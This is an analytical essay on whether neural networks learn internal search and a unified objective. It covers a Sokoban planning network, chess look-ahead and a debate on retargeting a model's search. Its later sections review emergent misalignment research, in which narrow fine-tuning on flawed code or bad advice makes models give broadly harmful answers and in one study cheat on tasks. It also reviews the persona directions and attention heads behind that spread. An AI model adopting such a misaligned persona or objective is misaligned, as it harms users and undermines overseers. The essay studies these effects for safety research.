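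Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by intervening on the network. In one level, a path grew backward from a target, turned a corner and hit a wall. Negative numbers spread back to the last junction, and the path then grew the other way. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They also erased the stored contents of the 59 path channels at each step, which lowered the share of levels solved by about 58 percentage points. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by about 10 points. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41 points, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

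One procedure covers all or nearly all positions, since the same kernels act on every square of every level. The network was trained on 10-by-10 levels. On much larger ones, paths faded before they reached their destination, but after the researchers multiplied one group of weights by a constant, the network solved a 40-by-40 level. (The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows that at 1.4 the plan for this level got stuck in a loop.) A table of stored solutions wouldn't extend to larger levels in this way. The architecture partly explains the result, however. A convolutional network applies the same kernels everywhere by design, and this one also reuses its layers from step to step, so the sharing didn't have to be learned. A transformer that plans within one pass has neither advantage.

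The network reads the targets from the picture of the level, so moving a target changes the plan, just as a new destination changes the route that A* finds. But the goal of pushing boxes onto targets is built into the kernels that start and extend the paths, so a user can't ask for something else, such as keeping the boxes apart. The search is therefore retargetable in Wentworth's sense only across target locations in one game.

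The network also relies heavily on specialized patterns. It has separate channels for each direction and for the near and distant future, and its kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning. Moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no reason that the researchers could find, and they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. This fits a suggestion from the person who proposed the heuristics hypothesis, that simple rules can carry out a search. The rules here are organized to propose moves, reject impossible ones and settle conflicts, and none of them would be much use without the others.

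Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, and give this Sokoban network as an example. They argue that transformers doing regression in context may optimize something, but not agentically. Their claim about the Sokoban network is mostly right by the 2019 definition, since the network chooses between rival routes by a standard it learned. The standard is unusual, though, because the network never scores finished plans and compares them.

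In one experiment, researchers tested a network whose training had penalized every move, so that shorter routes earned more. They started it with two half-built routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network took the longer route. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it took the shorter one. The network normally finds short routes because they connect first, not because it measures their length. Its internal standard therefore differs from the one in training. The difference is harmless in this case and shows only in situations that training did not produce.

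### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a harder test for a single procedure, because pieces move in different ways and experts rely heavily on pattern recognition. It also raises the question of how AlphaZero's network could play at about International Master level with its tree search switched off. Taufeeque and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Jenner and coauthors, *Evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess-playing neural network*, among the work that found mechanisms for looking a few moves ahead inside very strong chess networks. If so, these networks do some of their planning internally, and a set of rules mapping positions to moves doesn't fully describe them.

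However, a network could look a few moves ahead in more than one way. It might extend lines of play with general machinery, as the Sokoban network extends paths, or it might have learned thousands of familiar combinations, each including its own next moves, much as a strong player recognizes a standard checkmate. Either would leave traces of future moves inside the network. Taufeeque and colleagues note that the chess work covers particular mechanisms and not the whole algorithm. That work is therefore weak evidence about whether one procedure handles quiet positions, endgames and sharp attacks alike.

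The goal is also less adjustable than in Sokoban. The board position shows which squares matter, but the objective of winning is never an input. To test whether the look-ahead is retargetable, researchers could try to make the network look for ways to lose its queen, for example, and check whether it does so as skillfully as it looks for ways to win. Success would suggest that the same machinery can serve different goals. If the network only played worse, its knowledge of good moves and its look-ahead would probably be the same thing.

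### Many tasks from one family

In the controlled experiments, training on more tasks replaced stored solutions with one short procedure, as the compression argument predicts, up to a point. But the tasks in each experiment all came from one family. The regression tasks were all linear, and the Markov chains all had ten symbols and a memory of one step. A single formula is the best possible answer for every task in such a family, including those left out of training. In the terms of the extended toy model, the experiments added instances that shared nearly all of their structure. The model predicts general tuning and very little search in this case, as the experiments found.

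Raventós and colleagues came closer to making the tasks less alike when they raised the number of inputs in their regression problems from 8 to 16 to 32, which made the space of possible tasks vastly larger. The threshold rose only from about 16,000 tasks to about 33,000 and then about 66,000. So a network doesn't need to see a large fraction of the possible tasks to find the rule that covers them. The tasks remained linear, though, and the equivalent number for a language model is much less clear. The researchers point out that nobody knows how to sort a large body of text into tasks, let alone count them.

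A procedure learned on one family of tasks can carry over to a related family, along with an assumption that holds only in the first. Von Oswald and colleagues took transformers trained only on dynamical systems and gave them regression problems in the prompt, as a list of alternating questions and answers. The models improved with more examples, but less than they should have. In a dynamical system, every item in the sequence predicts the next, so the models also treated each answer as a clue to the following question. With ten examples, that adds nine false pairs to the ten real ones.

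Sokoban raises the same problem for search. Its 900,000 levels vary but share the same rules, and the kernels that extend a path also encode how a box moves. A network that learned ten such games could have ten planners, each general within its own game. Such a library of specialized planners would be consistent with everything researchers have found in the Sokoban network. Wentworth's argument from recursion gives a reason to expect training to merge the planners, since one loop for extending, pruning and choosing would take fewer bits than ten. But the saving would be small if each planner consists mostly of its game's rules. In the Sokoban network, largely the same weights implement the loop and the rules, so a second game could not reuse the loop unchanged.

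## Whether shared parts bring a shared objective

A network with ten planners for ten games would have a target built into each planner but no objective for the network as a whole. The safety worry behind the compression argument is about a model with one learned objective that governs everything it does and differs from the training objective. The worry therefore depends on both whether compression leads to search and whether the compressed network as a whole has an objective.

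Besides the mesa-objective, Hubinger and colleagues define a behavioral objective, which is the goal that a perfect method for inferring goals from actions would attribute to a system. Everything has one, even a bottle cap, whose behavioral objective is trivially to behave like a bottle cap. A network driven by one search has both objectives, and they should roughly agree because the search picks actions that score well on the mesa-objective. A library of specialists without search has only a behavioral objective. It may look like a sensible goal in familiar situations, since training shaped all the specialists with the same score, but nothing inside the network keeps it the same in unfamiliar ones.

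A library with a search subroutine is harder to classify. Two AI safety researchers spent most of a 2022 exchange finding out that they pictured such a library differently.

### The outermost call

Wentworth proposed aligning models by retargeting their search. Rohin Shah called this an interesting baseline but didn't want to rely on it, because he thought the models that matter would probably not run a retargetable search. He said the claim that they would was a very specific one about how intelligence works, and that the arguments for it were fairly weak. He also thought search was inefficient, since a model with 10¹⁵ operations can't consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or even a million, but then the result would depend mostly on which plans it generated, and changing the goal might not help.

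If the quality of generated plans follows a bell curve, the best of ten plans will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Generating more plans therefore helps if the model can judge them well, but a better generator could raise the average by more. The generator also limits what the model can achieve with a new goal. If a travel planner has learned to propose only flights, giving it the goal of low emissions will make it choose the cleanest flight, even when a train would emit less.

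Wentworth asked whether Shah was picturing only brute-force search. Shah said he had A* in mind too, but thought its heuristics were so specific that they would have to change along with the goal. Wentworth replied with his arguments about relaxation and about heuristics that depend mostly on the environment. Shah then described two systems that they might be talking about:

1. The system has a search subroutine. It formulates useful subgoals, turns each one into a search problem, calls the subroutine and acts on the result.
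2. The system is a search. It has a model of the world, a set of high-level actions and one goal function, which is its mesa-objective. It plans from the current state, takes the first step of the best plan and starts again.

Shah thought the hard part of aligning the first system would be the machinery that chooses the subgoals, which retargeting the search might not change. He asked why the search in the second system would be general, since it only ever has one goal and gradient descent should fill it with heuristics specific to that goal.

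Wentworth answered that he meant roughly the first system, although much of the subgoal selection would happen inside the search, through recursive calls on parts of a problem. This surprised Shah, who had assumed he meant the second because he didn't count the first as a mesa-optimizer. "What would its mesa objective be?" he asked. Shah argued that some part of the system must decide what to search for. If developers could replace that part with a fixed concept of human values without crippling the system, he asked, why hadn't gradient descent already replaced it with a fixed concept of reward?

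Wentworth replied that developers should retarget only the "outermost call" to the search, not every use of it. Suppose an assistant calls the search with the goal of arranging a conference, and the search calls itself to book a room and find flights for the speakers. If developers change the outermost goal, all of these subtasks change with it, and the search can still call itself with whatever subgoals the new goal requires. Changing the goal of the flight search would change only that subtask.

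Shah granted that a learned program could have this structure and saw no very strong reason why retargeting it would fail, though he wasn't clear where the system would store its concepts. He admitted that he had mainly overlooked recursion. He still expected systems to rely mostly on skills fitted closely to their training domains, with search playing only a "more cursory role".

The outermost call to the search is a good place to look for an objective, but we also need to know what sets the goal there. If training has fixed the goal, the system is close to one driven by a single search. If a user's request sets it, the search pursues whatever the user asks for, and the more pressing danger is that the system misreads the request. If different specialists call the search at different times, the system has many outermost calls, and they may have no common purpose.

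Wentworth didn't directly answer Shah's question about gradient descent, but counting bits gives a partial answer. Storing one fixed goal takes fewer bits than storing machinery that chooses goals, but only if the same goal works for every training task. A maze agent that always gets its reward at a door can store "reach a door". A language model has to answer thousands of different requests, so the shortest goal that fits them all is probably something like "do what this text calls for". The model must still work out a specific goal from that each time. Varied training may therefore favor a search subroutine while making a fixed objective for it less likely.

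Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether the search in an adult human could be retargeted. Shah expected that nobody could do this easily, even with the ability to read and edit the brain. Wentworth expected that it would basically work, but that the result would be quite unlike a human. He said that most people mostly act on stored answers and seldom use their general search, so someone with a fixed target would be unusually single-minded. On this view, an ordinary person has a general search but no fixed objective.

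### Abilities without a clean objective

Hubinger and colleagues wrote in a footnote that their underlying worry was optimization toward "some coherent but unsafe objective". They thought it reasonable to assume that a system that searches has enough structure for its objectives to be coherent, but added that "it is unclear both whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient".

The commenter under *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* who bet on heuristics in chess gave a reason to doubt that shared parts are sufficient for a shared objective. The commenter thought real tasks might produce systems that have broad abilities and can apply them in fairly new domains, but that don't divide cleanly into a mesa-objective and capabilities that serve it. Such a system would have no single obvious objective in unfamiliar situations. The commenter said this "undercuts the mesa optimization story"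 but did not say that it made the systems safe.

When asked for an example, the commenter pointed to humans, who may want a family and later decide to devote their lives to public service because it is more fulfilling. The other participant in the thread found this alarming in an AI system, because a system that follows norms today might change its mind after a sudden insight, as people sometimes do, and it would be hard to check in advance that it won't. The commenter agreed that this might make such systems more dangerous, but thought they might also be safer, because people could persuade them to adopt better goals.

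Clean separation matters for the compression argument because one stored objective with general machinery around it can be shorter than many partial preferences scattered through specialists. The commenter suspected that scattered preferences would run more efficiently, mostly because humans and animals seem to be built that way. But evolution faced limits on energy and time, so humans and animals are better evidence about systems under pressure to be fast than about systems under pressure to be short.

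### The wrong target without any search

A system can also pursue the wrong thing without searching. In a simple game used as an example in AI safety research, an agent collects keys and is rewarded for opening chests with them. Suppose every training maze has ten chests and two keys. Keys are scarce, so an agent that always walks to the nearest key and opens any chest it passes will do very well. In a maze with ten keys and two chests, the same agent will go on collecting keys after it has the two it needs.

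A small feedforward network, which computes its output in one pass without loops, could learn "go to the nearest key" as a direct response to what it sees. It would have no list of candidate plans or stored objective, yet it would behave as if it wanted as many keys as possible. For this reason, one forum post recommended that researchers stop framing the danger in terms of mesa-optimizers and speak instead of "malign generalization", where a system's capabilities carry over to new situations but its intended objective doesn't. The post also noted that people may not be mesa-optimizers by the 2019 definition, since the brain presumably has no part that explicitly encodes an objective for the rest to maximize.

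So a library without search can be misaligned, and search adds competence in pursuing the wrong target. If a wall stands between the agent and the nearest key, the reflex may leave the agent pressed against the wall, while a planner will find a way around. Hubinger and colleagues expected a mesa-optimizer to pursue its objective more reliably in new situations, because it works out its behavior from the objective each time. The danger from a library depends on how far its specialists' skills extend and whether their mistakes favor the same wrong target. The key game has only one specialist, so the second condition holds trivially. In a network with thousands of specialists, we might expect unrelated mistakes that mostly don't combine to favor any one target.

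### A narrow lesson that spreads

Experiments on language models give a reason to doubt that expectation. Researchers take a model already trained to be helpful and harmless and fine-tune it, meaning they train it a little further, on a narrow set of bad examples. In the original experiment, by Betley and coauthors, the examples were 6,000 pieces of code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance by praising dictators, an effect called emergent misalignment. It gave such answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

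If the network were a collection of unrelated specialists, bad code should have damaged only the coding specialist. The finding most relevant to compression, from Soligo, Turner and coauthors, is that training reaches a generally misaligned solution much more easily than a narrowly misaligned one, judged by measures of efficiency and stability. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a narrow solution that fitted the data equally well and left other behavior alone. They found no clear case, and differences between runs with similar training loss shrank as they tested on more questions. They used only one model and one dataset, and the runs may all have ended near the same solution, so a narrow one could still exist elsewhere.

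Compression might explain why fine-tuning a model on reckless medical advice can make it reckless on other subjects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model already has a setting for the kind of adviser it imitates, and that switching it from careful to reckless takes 10 bits. Limiting the switch to medicine requires another rule, "only if the question is medical", which might take 30 more. Both versions fit the fine-tuning data perfectly because the data contain only medical questions, so a preference for short changes picks the general one. None of this involves a search. The specialists would share a disposition, a tendency that shows up in answers on many subjects.

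### Where the shared disposition is

The example assumes that the setting exists before the fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this in a model with 14 billion parameters. The model read identical responses twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as careful, so the differences in its activations came only from the description of the speaker. Nadaf reduced these differences to four directions in each of four unrelated domains, including code. The sets of directions from different domains had an average overlap of 0.51, where identical sets score 1 and random sets score about 0.0008.

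He then removed these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to a model that had never had the harmful training raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 percent. The same amount of bad data also did more damage when it came from four domains instead of one, and his controls for variety didn't fully explain the difference. We'd expect this if every domain were evidence about the same character. But removing the directions also eliminated the narrow bad behavior, so this experiment doesn't separate the general disposition from the specific behavior the training taught.

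Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, came closer to separating them. They identified a small set of weights that contributed to emergent misalignment in one domain and set them to zero before fine-tuning the model on bad examples. The model still learned the narrow behavior, but it gave fewer misaligned answers elsewhere. In most cases, zeroing weights they had identified using one subject, such as medicine, also reduced the spread of misalignment after training on another, such as finance. Zeroing random weights had no such effect, and neither did zeroing the weights that help a model comply with harmful requests. The latter result suggests that a model has more than one shared disposition to do harm.

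The attention heads overlap too. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned copies of one 3-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. For each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how strongly they pushed the model's activations toward misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies, whereas random picks would almost never agree on even one. They then gave each copy's top five heads their original outputs from before the fine-tuning:

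| Training data | Misaligned answers | After reverting the top five heads | After reverting five random heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

When the researchers moved the outputs of the three common heads from one copy to another, those outputs had much the same effect as the second copy's own. This addresses the problem Li and Subramani raised, that tasks can share a component without using it for the same purpose. But the test used only nine prompts, and all three copies started from the same model. The copies may agree because those heads already had that role in the original model, which would fit Nadaf's account. The experiment can't show that a preference for short programs gave the heads that role.

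### Doubts about the compression reading

"Easier to reach" need not mean "shorter". Nadaf contrasts two explanations of emergent misalignment. On the inference account, competent bad advice is evidence about its author, and training on it revises the model's general representation of who is speaking. On the accumulation account, training pushes weights in whatever direction helps with the narrow task, and some of those weights also govern other behavior. Only the inference account resembles the bit count. His experiments mostly favor it, but in his own fine-tunes on code, the insecure examples led to misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2 percent of cases and the supposedly harmless educational versions in 4.5 to 8.0 percent, the reverse of the original result.

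If pressure toward simple solutions caused the spread, increasing that pressure should increase the spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, varied two common forms of it, weight decay and the rank of the update, which limits how many independent directions the weights can change in. They described the spread with a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

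Here *p*<sub>trained</sub> is the share of unsafe answers in the training domain, and *p*<sub>other</sub> is the share in another domain. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. α is a constant, and the slope β measures how strongly behavior in the other domain follows behavior in the training domain.

Across five models and many training settings, the points for a given pair of domains fell close to one line. In the main model, changing the weight decay or the rank moved the slope by at most 0.13. The choice of which layers to train mattered more. For medical training and questions about home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. Suppose 50 percent of medical answers and 16 percent of repair answers are unsafe. If further training raises the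 medical figure to 84 percent, the repair figure should rise to about 36 percent with the first slope and about 26 percent with the second.

This is limited evidence against the compression reading, because weight decay is a poor stand-in for description length, as the experiments on tiny recurrent networks showed. The effect of depth suggests a different explanation, in which a change in an early layer affects everything that later layers compute, while a late change has fewer ways to affect other behavior. But a second trait, excessive flattery, spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained.

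How far a learned behavior spreads also depends on which character the training changes. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained a model under a special prompt that gave it a role such as "Playful Mentor" or "Competitor". Behavior learned in such a role tended to stay there. It spread much further when the model had first been trained, on 8,000 ordinary web texts, to respond in the role as it would by default. The measure of how narrow the behavior stayed fell in all nine conditions. For cheating on tasks in the Competitor role, it fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. So a model can hold several separate dispositions at once, and a learned behavior becomes general when it changes the default one.

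*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spreads fairly evenly from one subject to another but less evenly from one kind of task to another, and is usually strongest when the task stays the same. When acting as a tutor, across many subjects, a model that had learned to be a bad tutor misbehaved much more than one that had learned to write bad critiques. A forum critic went further about the earlier experiments, arguing that misalignment crosses only weakly from code to conversation, and that the strong results come from moving between topics within open-ended advice, which is itself a fairly narrow kind of task. This is a fair criticism of the word "broad", but bad advice about medicine, money and sports still uses some of the same weights and heads.

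### From a disposition to an objective

A reckless adviser gives bad answers whenever someone asks, while an agent with a goal would take steps toward some result and choose different steps if the first ones failed. The experiments on emergent misalignment mostly score single answers to questions, so they can't distinguish between the two.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a way that shared parts and a shared objective could be connected. They propose that a language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic, the AI company that published the work, is confident that this is an important part of how current assistants behave. It is less sure that this fully explains their behavior, and leaves open whether later training also gives models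 goals beyond producing plausible text, or agency apart from the characters they simulate.

Shah asked what the mesa-objective of a library with a search subroutine would be, since the goal changes with every call. On this picture, the character could influence which goals go into the outermost calls and so give those calls something in common, as a person's temperament does for their plans. This would not require a stored criterion that ranks every outcome. A narrow fine-tune that made the character reckless or hostile might then change the goals of many searches at once, and the searches would be just as capable.

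Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a capable model on bad medical advice and then giving it long tasks with no medical content, such as organizing the conference. If the disposition affects only the wording and quality of its answers, the model should do the job carelessly but aim at the same result. If the disposition affects the outermost call, the model should plan competently for a different result.
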